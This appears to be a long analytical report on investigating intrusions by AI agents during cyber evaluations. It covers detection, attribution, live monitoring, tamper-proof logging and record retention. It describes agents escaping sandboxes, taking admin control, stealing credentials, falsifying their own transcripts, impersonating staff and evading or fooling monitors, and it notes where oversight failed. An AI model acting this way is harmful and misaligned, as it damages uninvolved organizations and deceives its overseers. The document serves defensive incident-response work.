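Hugging Face estimates that the models did in hours what would usually take days. Gadi Evron, a security executive who hosted the team's briefing, says in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents. Nobody repeated the investigation without the models, so these are impressions, but the saving was clearly large. The Cloud Security Alliance advises organizations to check in advance that they have a model that will analyze malicious code, including an open-weight one as a fallback. A small company probably can't run such a model itself and would do better to ask whether its outside incident responders can.

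Some of what agents log is false, which further weakens their logs as evidence. Evron lists invented output among the main features of the attack, along with comments in the logs that read like an agent's reasoning. An agent may record that it has gained administrator access when it has misread an error message. Investigators therefore need to check every important claim against a record that the agent did not write. They need to check claims from the model doing the analysis in the same way, since it can also invent things.

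### Listing the credentials and data touched

Investigators then have to use the timeline to list every credential the intruder could have copied and the data it reached. The credentials are more urgent, because the intruder may still be able to use them.

A plain search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, according to noze, because the agents had encoded and encrypted much of what they took. The team found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic. An organization that stopped after the plain search would have left three quarters of the exposed credentials working, with no obvious sign of its mistake. Replacing every credential the intruder could have reached is therefore safer than replacing only those known to be exposed, and Evron lists the ability to do so quickly as the first lesson for immediate response.

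Investigators need to separate the data an intruder could have opened from the data it read, copied or changed. Each conclusion usually depends on a different kind of record. Hugging Face found that the agents had read an internal database but never written to it, and it used records of network traffic volumes to rule out bulk copying. It checked its published software by comparing each package's digest, a short code computed from the contents, with the expected value. It found that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, and that the only customer records they had accessed were technical data about searches.

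There are two versions of the company's description of those five datasets. In one, the datasets contained solutions to the benchmark challenges. In the other, which Schneier quotes, the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to those challenges. The second version is more careful because it gives the basis for the conclusion.

A finding that nothing has changed also needs careful reading, because changes may have been made and then removed. Noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits or branches in its code, yet the same summary describes an agent opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) to probe the company's build system. OpenAI explains that the agents modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which set off an automated build, but the request was closed and the branch deleted without the change reaching any release.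 Someone who inspected only the repository's current state could miss all of this, so the place to look is the platform's log of past events.

Swarm traces has since added to the public evidence, describing agents searching Hugging Face's Slack, its internal messaging system, for information about their own evaluation. An affected organization should therefore treat its inventory as provisional until it has compared findings with the developer, which holds the transcripts.

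### Signs of an agent

Before looking for the responsible developer, an organization needs some reason to think the intruder was an AI agent. The signs in the first column below come from Evron's notes and the Cloud Security Alliance's list of indicators. Each sign has other possible causes.

| Sign | Why an agent might produce it | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at once | An evaluator runs many copies of a test in parallel | Scanning software, or a group of people |
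| Repeating something that has already worked | Separate runs may not know what earlier ones did | A script stuck in a loop |
| A brilliant step followed by a clumsy one | Models are much better at some tasks than at others | A beginner using an expert's tools |
| Routes that no human would take | An agent tries whatever its tools allow | A person laying a false trail |
| Invented results, or comments that read like reasoning | A language model writes as it works | A person whose AI assistant wrote the commands |
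| Names of benchmarks in files or requests | The agent is trying to solve a test | A researcher working on the same benchmark |

Several of these signs appeared together at Hugging Face, on a scale that few human groups could match. Swarm traces puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700, and Redwood Research counted more than 70,000 messages and files passed between agents on their shared message board. The agents also made strange detours, such as searching the company's internal messages for details of an AI evaluation, which a thief looking for something to sell would have no reason to do.

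Even strong evidence that software chose each step of an intrusion doesn't show whether a person chose the target, because human criminals can direct agents too. Evron reports that legitimate use of agents on a platform like Hugging Face resembles an attack. A rule that blocked all agent-like activity would therefore block many of the platform's own users.

An agent may show few of these signs. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it worked out what it could do. On July 10 the attack slowed to about 47 recorded actions an hour. A lone agent that simply logs in, as in some of Anthropic's cases, may show none of the signs.

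### Attribution by matching evidence

Hugging Face established early on that it was dealing with an agent, but not whose agent it was. In its July 16 disclosure, it said it didn't know which model had driven the attack. The model could have been a commercial one that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or an open-weight one with no safeguards. Hugging Face didn't mention that the attack might have come from a developer's own test.

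The evidence available at the time pointed to the Modal customer's container and the user account at Organization 1, whose owners were victims themselves. The agents passed their commands through ordinary public web services, which did not identify anyone in particular. Even OpenAI's inquiry as a customer on July 17 did not reveal the connection.

On July 20, OpenAI's responders were investigating alerts about its internal systems that had seemed unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face when they found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from the Organization 1 account. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced and, as Willison recounts, learned that the company had already revoked them because an intruder had used them in the attack. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials during its own response. The company also said its investigation had found the same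 Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's internal package server.

These matches differ in strength. Some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where several unrelated people could have found them, so OpenAI says only that the matching credentials made it possible that the two companies were looking at the same incident. The hostname is better evidence, since an outsider would have little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research network. The storage account is useful because each company found it independently. All three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Neither company could have made the comparison alone, because a hostname means little to an investigator who doesn't know whose server it is.

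Attribution is much weaker without a developer's cooperation. Cable and colleagues connected the activity they found on a web-scanning service to OpenAI's agents partly because it collapsed on the same day as activity already traced to them on a public wiki. This is decent circumstantial evidence, stronger than similar tactics alone. For the Department of Education site, Transluce found tactics consistent with OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempt to the company. The data the agents wanted appeared to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark. The match helps identify the task but not the developer, since other companies can run the benchmark on their own models.

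Epoch AI got further with its October events because it connected them to Trajectory Labs, an organization with records of the test. When an agent impersonates staff, as one did there, the affected organization can also ask the employee whether they wrote the message, which requires no technical skill.

### What to check after a suspected test

An organization that suspects an agent reached its systems during someone's test can search them without waiting for a warning. Willison reports that the Wikimedia Foundation began searching its own platforms after it heard about agents on other sites. The organization first has to decide how far back to search. Cable and colleagues have moderately good evidence of agents using the scanning service in March 2026 and weaker evidence from November 2025, and they found similar activity as late as September 16. A search from November 2025 to the present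 would cover all of these dates, if the organization's logs go back that far.

Patterns in the requests are more informative than network addresses. Many agents worked through web archives, scanning services and other people's accounts, so a search limited to AI developers' addresses would miss much of the activity. In the 40 seconds before the break-in attempt at the Department of Education, the agents sent a run of requests with strange values in place of a state's code. Short bursts of malformed requests around one piece of public data are worth investigating, particularly if the data would answer an oddly specific research question.

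A company whose name sounds made up has another reason to check for an intrusion. In the shared-name cases, Irregular had given the models the fictional company's name along with addresses inside the simulation. An agent that mistook a real company for the fictional one might have tried usernames, machines or databases that existed only in the exercise. Failed logins under the names of people the company never employed would be a useful clue.

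Anyone with accounts on a software or data platform should look for repositories, datasets or labels that no colleague created, even if nothing else seems wrong. One of OpenAI's agents added a new label to a stranger's existing repository. Elsewhere, OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a single public dataset. If a credential has ever been public, its owner should replace it without waiting to learn who used it.

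Researchers have also published records that anyone can search for their own domain name. Cable and colleagues released tens of thousands of requests from the scanning service, and Swarm traces offers its evidence on the Hugging Face attack for download. The later study by Cable and colleagues used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive through which agents had also sent requests. A match is a good reason to investigate, but finding no match is only weak evidence that an organization was unaffected, because Majid and colleagues found gaps in the public record.

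Finally, the organization can ask the companies that hold the transcripts to search them. Judging by the July 20 match, it should send exact times in UTC, the accounts and hostnames involved, and some means of comparing credentials. For a long random token, it can send a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the token that lets the company check for a match without receiving the token. It should write to several developers and to any evaluator it suspects, because one faulty exercise sent models from different developers to the same domain. It should also ask what each company searched, because a company that reports finding nothing may have missed an incident, as Anthropic's first search did.

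## Finding an intrusion from the developer's or evaluator's side

A developer or evaluator has three ways to discover that its agents have broken into someone else's systems. Security tools may raise an alert about the machines and networks on which the tests run, a monitor may read the agent's reasoning and commands during each run, or someone may search the transcripts afterward. Alerts led OpenAI and AISI to their incidents, and transcript searches uncovered all four of Anthropic's. Live monitoring uncovered none of these incidents because none of the three organizations had a monitor built for that purpose on those runs.

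### Alerts from security tools

Most organizations already have ordinary security tools that react to technical events, such as a network scan or an unusual flow of data. These tools can catch an agent without analyzing its task, but a person then has to work out what the event means. OpenAI had several warnings before it realized that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Warning | What staff did |
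|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow | Not reported |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged a scan of the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym agents and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after agents' traffic had knocked out the internal package server | Found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, took it offline and replaced it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
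| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A security tool flagged unusual account activity connected with the package server | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

After the June 27 alert, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents were passing messages through the package server and using it to move around the network, but the on-call staff let the run continue. A network scan looks like ordinary work when an agent's task is to hack something, which may be why it caused so little concern.

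The evidence on July 5 was much stronger, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, eight days after responders had identified it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found, reported the flaw to the server software's maker and resumed testing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the joint METR and Redwood Research study of the incident, dates the earliest of the new runs it examined to about 21:00 UTC on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again about three hours later.

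OpenAI's timeline shows no alert during the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alert came six days after the attack ended and concerned later activity on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect them to the attack. After the alert, staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

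The Tor alarm at AISI on July 28 also came from a general security tool. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code the agent had submitted. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and it also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

AISI detected the misbehavior partly by luck. The agent had been misbehaving since July 25, and it set off an alarm only because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The alarm led staff to a single run, and they found the others by reviewing all 122 runs. Anthropic counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, or about 21 percent. An evaluator that investigated only the run that set off the alarm would have missed most of the affected runs.

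### Deciding when to stop

An alert prevents harm only if somebody has the authority to stop the test and a rule for when to stop it. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after confirming that its agents were misusing internal systems, while AISI shut everything down and then investigated. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AISI could see a real outside project under attack, whereas the activity OpenAI had traced in June was on its own network.

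Timing probably mattered too. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, the last at about five on a Sunday morning in California. AISI's came on a Tuesday morning, when the people who understood the evaluation were presumably at work.

OpenAI has since written a stricter rule. Its new monitoring system is meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't prove within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

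Under the new rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. They could hardly have called that alert false after tracing it to real activity. However, the rule applies only to alerts that somebody classifies as severe, and OpenAI is still developing the criteria. Its draft list includes attempts to get around a security boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents, both of which occurred in June.

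If both steps go as planned, a test should stop within about an hour of the monitor detecting the activity. That would match AISI's response time and be much faster than the five and a half hours OpenAI took in July. However, an agent may have been active for some time before the monitor detects it, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute notification as a goal.

Restarting a test also needs a rule. Before July 7, OpenAI had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but its leaders had not understood how the agents were cooperating, and the agents soon found another way out. A stricter rule would allow testing to resume only after someone had read the transcripts of the affected runs, explained what the agents had been trying to do, and checked whether they had reached any outside party.

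Anthropic was more cautious. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it started looking for incidents, although it had found only transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. Pausing loses some testing time if the suspicion is wrong, but it limits the damage if the suspicion is right.

Staff can also undermine a good monitor by dismissing its warnings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who rejected valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use too long. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning. An evaluator could require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person check the serious ones.

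### Searching past transcripts

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. Sampling can show how common a behavior is but is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic now knows of seven runs that led to break-ins. A random sample of 10 percent of transcripts would have had about a 52 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a 1 percent sample about a 7 percent chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognize the break-in.

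Anthropic's first full search covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic had AI agents carry out the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that had also been connected to the internet. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident.

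The METR and Redwood investigation of OpenAI had a similar problem. For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which raised the number of transcripts they reviewed to about 1,300. In both cases, preparing records for an outside investigator exposed gaps in the developer's own selection. An evaluator can look for such gaps itself by comparing a full list of test environments with the transcripts it has searched.

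After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, along with training environments, the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a task) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

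The initial scan therefore passed on about 1.9 percent of the transcripts. That still left 9.2 million to review, or about 1.3 million for every one of the seven runs that contained a break-in and 2.3 million for every incident. A person spending 15 minutes on each transcript would need about 1,150 working years, so some further automated review was unavoidable.

The number of transcripts people must read then depends on the automated reviewer's false-alarm rate. The table below shows the workload at three assumed rates, again at 15 minutes per transcript and a 40-hour week.

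| Assumed false-alarm rate | False alarms among 9.2 million transcripts | Human time needed | False alarms per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 230 hours, or about 6 weeks for one person | About 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 2,300 hours, or about 58 weeks | About 1,300 |
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 23,000 hours, or about 11 years | About 13,000 |

Even a reviewer that wrongly flags only one transcript in a thousand would give people about 1,300 false alarms for every real intrusion, and they would probably come to expect the next alarm to be false. Ranking the results by severity and grouping them by test environment would help, since a fault in one environment can affect many runs.

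Fifteen minutes is also probably too little time to review a long run. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 2,000 actions and did not find the real company until about action 1,816. Someone who read only the first three quarters would have seen the model attack only its intended target.

### When a wider search finds nothing more

The wider search is good evidence that break-ins like the four known ones were rare in Anthropic's tests. It covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the July search, from many more kinds of work, and found no new case as serious. If agents had regularly broken into outside companies during training, for example, a search this large should have found some cases.

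Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but it is weak evidence of how many others the search could have missed. A search that detected only 47 percent of incidents like these, and so missed more than half, would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like before it designed the search, which makes them an easier test than an unfamiliar case.

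The search would also have missed any intrusion whose transcript lacked the signs of internet access that the initial scan was looking for. Anthropic's conclusion covers only cases of "similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones. A developer can search only the transcripts it has kept or can obtain from outside evaluators, so a clean result doesn't rule out intrusions in tests whose records are missing.

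A developer reporting that it found nothing more should therefore say which tests it searched, what it looked for, how many results people checked and how well the search worked on cases its designers had not seen. An affected organization could then judge whether the search would have found its own incident.

### Errors by AI reviewers and false records

People can't read millions of transcripts, so the quality of a search depends heavily on the AI models that do most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze transcripts that were often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They spent roughly $400,000 in API credits over six days, or about $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing Anthropic's 9.2 million transcripts would cost about $2.8 billion. A simple search for intrusions should cost far less per transcript, because their transcripts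 were unusually long and they were trying to explain a complicated attack, but it will also be much shallower.

Even with that much computing, the AI reviewers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless-sounding description. The investigators found that the reviewing model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The model was also one of the two involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

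The transcripts were not completely reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, an agent had made the record show a command or result that did not match what had happened. The alterations the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but their automated check missed several known cases, so the true share is probably higher. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

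OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Perhaps the logs accurately recorded results that were themselves false. Either way, the false entries could mislead someone trying to establish what an agent did to another company.

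The agents were trying to fool the software they thought would score their tests, and the investigators saw no sign that the agents meant to deceive human readers. The agents discussed the tampering openly in their written reasoning, which makes this kind of tampering easier to find. Transcripts still need an independent check, for example against the outbound traffic log, as do the agent logs that a victim recovers.

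### Monitoring runs as they happen

Of the three methods, only live monitoring is designed to stop an agent before it reaches anyone outside. An infrastructure alert may also stop the agent in time if it disturbs something on the way out, but a transcript review comes too late. Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly when employees used them for coding. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools.

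OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then stopped the evaluation, Hugging Face would probably have escaped the attack, but the page might have come too late to protect other victims. The breach came on July 11, so a page a little over a day earlier could have arrived on July 10, after the agents had already taken over the Modal customer's container and used the account at Organization 1. The page might also have come earlier, since OpenAI says only "more than a day."

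The estimate also doesn't cover how staff would have responded. On July 5 they had direct evidence that agents had taken over a server, and testing resumed two days later. METR and Redwood did not check the estimate, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of their investigation.

Anthropic describes a monitor it has built that automatically blocks an action, ends the task and alerts someone if the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. This avoids the delay of waiting for a person to decide, and the evaluator usually loses only one run to a false alarm. The monitor is less effective when many agents are cooperating, as they were at OpenAI, because the others can continue after one is stopped. Staff therefore still need a quick way to shut down the whole evaluation.

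The monitor also has to distinguish the attack an evaluator asked for from an attack on an uninvolved third party. The filters on Anthropic's released models can't do this. In tests on the first three incidents, they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would have blocked legitimate evaluations too. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of each exercise, including the permitted targets and actions. This is especially important when a test allows internet access.

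In retrospective tests, Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents, but that one type of offline monitor would have missed one incident.

Both companies tested their own monitors on cases they had already studied. Such tests can expose a weakness, as Anthropic's did, but success is weaker evidence because the designers knew what kind of behavior to look for. The results don't show how well the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of intrusion or a future model that behaves differently.

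A test on known intrusions also doesn't measure false alarms, which depend on how the monitor reacts to ordinary runs. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents in July. If one in every thousand of 30,000 runs set off a false alarm, staff would receive 30 false pages. Under OpenAI's rule, they would have half an hour to disprove each one or pause the activity. Frequent false alarms would put them under pressure to dismiss warnings quickly or make the monitor less sensitive.

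Independent testing gives better evidence. Before the incidents became known, METR (2026) had a researcher act as a misbehaving model inside Anthropic. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR concluded that doing so would be very hard for current models.

METR has since published one review of Anthropic's safety claims, but it does not establish how well the company can detect intrusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. METR should be able to test more in its separate investigation of the four incidents, because Anthropic has agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information.

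Evaluators can start collecting this evidence without waiting for outsiders. One team can stage harmless imitations of an intrusion, without telling the people who run the monitors, and record how many the monitors catch and how long staff take to stop the test. OpenAI plans something similar, with automated checks that regularly test whether its controls are working. Staged intrusions would measure the whole response, including the decisions that failed on June 27 and July 5.

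## What to log, and for how long

Investigators of a possible break-in by an agent have to establish whether any run reached an outside system and, if so, which run, which system, and what the agent took or changed there. Transcripts cover much of this, but agents can falsify parts of them, and transcripts don't always identify the machine at the other end of a connection. Investigators therefore also need an outbound traffic log, a record of every connection leaving a test environment, kept by equipment the agent cannot alter.

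| Question | Records that help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did any run reach an outside system? | Every outbound connection, including blocked attempts; whether the test was supposed to be offline |
| Which system? | The name the agent's machine looked up; the address and port it connected to |
| What did the agent take or change? | The transcript, with every tool call and result; the amount of data sent and received; the credentials used; accounts, files and messages created outside |
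| Which run did it? | A run identifier and a synchronized time on every record; the exact model version |

Name lookups are worth logging but easy to overlook. Before a computer connects to a website, it uses a name server to look up the numerical address for the domain name. Cloud companies put many customers behind one address and later reassign it, so after a few months the address may no longer identify the victim, but the name usually will. In the shared-name cases, a lookup of the fictional company's domain that returned a public address would have exposed the mistake.

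Investigators need a list of everything an agent created outside its environment so that someone can clean it up. In the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had registered an email address and a PyPI account and published three versions of its package. Things an agent leaves behind can also help later agents. OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the company's package server and used it to regain administrator access.

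The evaluator has to assign the run identifier. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the package server, so the login alone was not enough to tell one run from another. The agents chose names for themselves on their message board, but these confused investigators. Wijk and colleagues at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

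The time on each record should also come from outside the sandbox. During training, one OpenAI agent gave itself administrator rights to change the recorded time of a post on a test social media site. Even without tampering, systems running in parallel can have inconsistent clocks, as Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), their study of incident reporting for agents.

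### Tracing an outside address to a run

Suppose an invented company, Northwick Supplies, discovers that somebody at the address 198.51.100.24 downloaded its customer records on May 12. The address belongs to an evaluator, whose outbound traffic log contains this entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 2026-05-12 14:07:31 |
| Run identifier | CY-0512-0387 |
| Declared network state | Offline |
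| Internal address | 10.20.7.41 |
| Public address and port | 198.51.100.24, port 50412 |
| Name looked up | db.northwick.example |
| Destination address and port | 203.0.113.80, port 443 |
| Data sent / received | 6 kilobytes / 2.3 megabytes |
| Action taken | Connection allowed; alarm raised |

At the time, 400 runs were sharing that public address, much as the computers in an office share one internet connection, so the address identifies the evaluator but not the run. The equipment that lets the runs share the address gives each connection a port number. If Northwick recorded port 50412, the evaluator can find the matching log entry almost immediately. Many web servers don't record the visitor's port. Without it, the evaluator has to search for connections to Northwick's address at about the right time. Northwick's clock is 40 seconds slow, so the evaluator searches two minutes either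 side of the time Northwick recorded.

The evaluator then uses the run identifier to find the transcript. The internal address alone would not identify the run, because the evaluator gave 10.20.7.41 to another run the next morning. The transcript shows a tool call at 14:07:30 that requested the customer table and a result of about 2.3 megabytes, which matches the log. The evaluator can now see which model was responsible and how the agent got the password. It also searches the whole log for Northwick's address and finds two more runs that had connected to Northwick without the company noticing.

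Tracing is harder when an agent works through somebody else's system, as OpenAI's agents often did. The victim sees the intermediary's address, and the evaluator's log lists the intermediary instead of the victim. Investigators then need the transcript or the intermediary's records to connect the agent to the victim.

The amount of data an agent sends can be informative even when the contents are unreadable. One of OpenAI's agents encrypted a private 16-megabyte archive and uploaded it in five parts. Five unexplained uploads of that total size in a connection log would be a good reason to open the transcript.

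### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, an evaluator needs at least one record that no agent can change. Even an accurate transcript can be misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and the monitors missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. A connection record shows the same destination regardless of what the agent believed or wrote.

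The recording equipment should be at the edge of the test network, where all outgoing traffic has to pass. It should send its records to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone running the test change or delete old ones. That storage should be under a separate account, and no machine the agent can reach should hold the account's password.

A chain of hashes makes tampering with the log detectable. Each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash, so if someone changes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. An intruder with full control of the storage could recalculate all the hashes, but the evaluator can detect this by copying the latest hash to an unconnected system every few minutes and comparing it with the log.

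The log also has to cover changes to the network. On July 19, OpenAI's agents created load balancers in the company's public cloud. These direct incoming traffic, and they may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. Monitoring equipment that covered only the original exit could have missed traffic on the new route. OpenAI is introducing a common monitoring baseline that covers account permissions, network activity and configuration changes.

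### An alarm for tests that should be offline

Logs help detect harm only if someone reads them, as the law firm Lowenstein pointed out in its analysis of the Anthropic incidents. In a September letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. He also complained that the company had not released the logs requested in August. Anthropic had already acknowledged in July that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

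Reviewing the logs of a hacking test is difficult because, as Irregular points out, existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate attacks. But if the test is supposed to be offline, monitoring can simply raise an alarm on any outside connection except the one to the model, whatever the agent is doing.

This rule would have worked well in the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30 of 1,881, and at around action 1,400 it published the package that real machines installed. An alarm at the first connection would have stopped the run more than 1,300 actions before the package could harm anyone.

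The alarm has to be where the agents' traffic reaches the internet. In Irregular's tests the open connection was in the evaluator's environment, so an alarm on the developer's own network might have missed it. At OpenAI, the sandboxes connected to an internal package server, which then contacted the internet for them. Its connections to public software registries were legitimate, so an alarm there would have needed a list of permitted destinations. After OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, the first outside site its agents reached was an open-source project's bug tracker, at 00:06 UTC on July 8. An alarm for unlisted destinations could have gone off then, three days before the agents breached Hugging Face's production systems.

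The rule would not have helped AISI, which had deliberately given its agents internet access. Connections to GitHub were normal in that test, so a connection alone would not show whether the agent was reading a project's code or submitting malicious code to it. When access is allowed, the evaluator needs to record what the agent does at each site, which usually means sending its traffic through a proxy that can read encrypted requests. The evaluator can then set alarms for creating an account, posting a message, uploading a file or using a credential that the test didn't supply. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October.

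Anthropic set out similar requirements on August 31 for organizations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. These organizations should block internet access by default, check that it is blocked before every evaluation, and continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably stop a run that goes out of scope.

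### How long to keep the records

Records are useful only if they still exist when an investigation starts. The table below compares four retention periods with the 14-day median delay for intrusions by humans and the estimated delays in Anthropic's April and January incidents.

| Records kept for | Found after 14 days | April incident, found after 85 to 114 days | January incident, found after 182 to 242 days |
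|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Available | Lost | Lost |
| 90 days | Available | Available only if it happened on April 25 or later | Lost |
| 180 days | Available | Available | Lost by 2 to 62 days |
| 365 days | Available | Available | Available, with 123 to 183 days to spare |

Thirty days is too short a time to keep logs. Casar's letter dates the incident involving Anthropic's research model to June, and logs kept for 30 days would have covered it only if it happened on June 24 or later. They would also miss the beginning of any intrusion that lasts more than a month.

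Keeping logs for 90 days is a common standard but leaves little margin. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents wrote files to the package server this year as early as April 20, exactly 90 days before the July 19 alert that led to the discovery. With 90-day logs, the first evidence of the agents misusing the server would have been about to disappear when the investigation began.

An evaluator can save some records by suspending deletion as soon as it suspects an incident, before confirming it. If Anthropic had kept records for 180 days and stopped deleting them on July 23, when it began its review, it would still have had everything since January 24, including records of the January incident if it happened in the last eight days of the month. If it had waited until staff found the incident in August, it would already have deleted all of January's records.

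Of these four periods, only a year would have preserved the records of every incident in the table. Even a year may be too short for intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, so several years would be safer for records that are cheap to store.

### Full transcripts or connection records

Storage costs depend mostly on whether the evaluator keeps full transcripts or only connection records. Assume that a run has 2,000 actions and that each action, with its reasoning and result, takes up 5,000 bytes. The transcript is then 10 megabytes. Assume also that the run produces 1,000 connection and name-lookup records of 250 bytes each, or a quarter of a megabyte in total. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a year's storage would cost:

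| Records | For 141,006 runs, as in Anthropic's first search | For 481 million, as in its wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | 1.4 terabytes; about $340 | 4,800 terabytes; about $1.15 million |
| Connection records | 35 gigabytes; about $8 | 120 terabytes; about $29,000 |

These figures are rough. Some cyber transcripts are much larger than 10 megabytes, while many of the 481 million were probably shorter. Compression would lower the cost of storing both kinds of record, and backups and search indexes would add to it. But even if the estimate for cyber evaluations is ten times too low, keeping every full transcript for a year would cost only a few thousand dollars, so cost is a poor reason to delete them early.

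Storing full transcripts of all training and testing is expensive enough to justify keeping some for less time than others. A developer could keep full transcripts of high-risk tests for at least a year, delete routine ones sooner, and keep connection records for every run much longer. After a transcript is deleted, the connection records would still show that the run had reached an outside system, though often not what it did there.

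Recording the full contents of network traffic can take much more storage than keeping transcripts. One of OpenAI's agents downloaded a private file of 731 megabytes, as large as 73 of the transcripts assumed here. A connection record would include the size of that download and take up only a few hundred bytes.

### What researchers propose

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and identifies the records needed to test each one. A cause may lie in the system, such as its training or the software around the model, or in the circumstances, such as the task and the tools available. The agent may also have made an error in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In the shared-name case, the false statement that the model had no internet access was part of the circumstances, while attacking a company it had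 recognized as real was an error in deciding. Network logs can't distinguish between these causes, so investigators also need the prompts and the model's reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and companies deploying agents store complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for the software components around it. They should also record how an agent gained access to each tool, such as by receiving a credential or creating its own account. Public incident reports could contain redacted logs, while investigators could request fuller ones. In serious cases, investigators may need to reconstruct the incident with the same model version and settings. Anthropic needed both to re-run its own incidents, so an evaluator that keeps the transcript but loses the model version can answer fewer questions.

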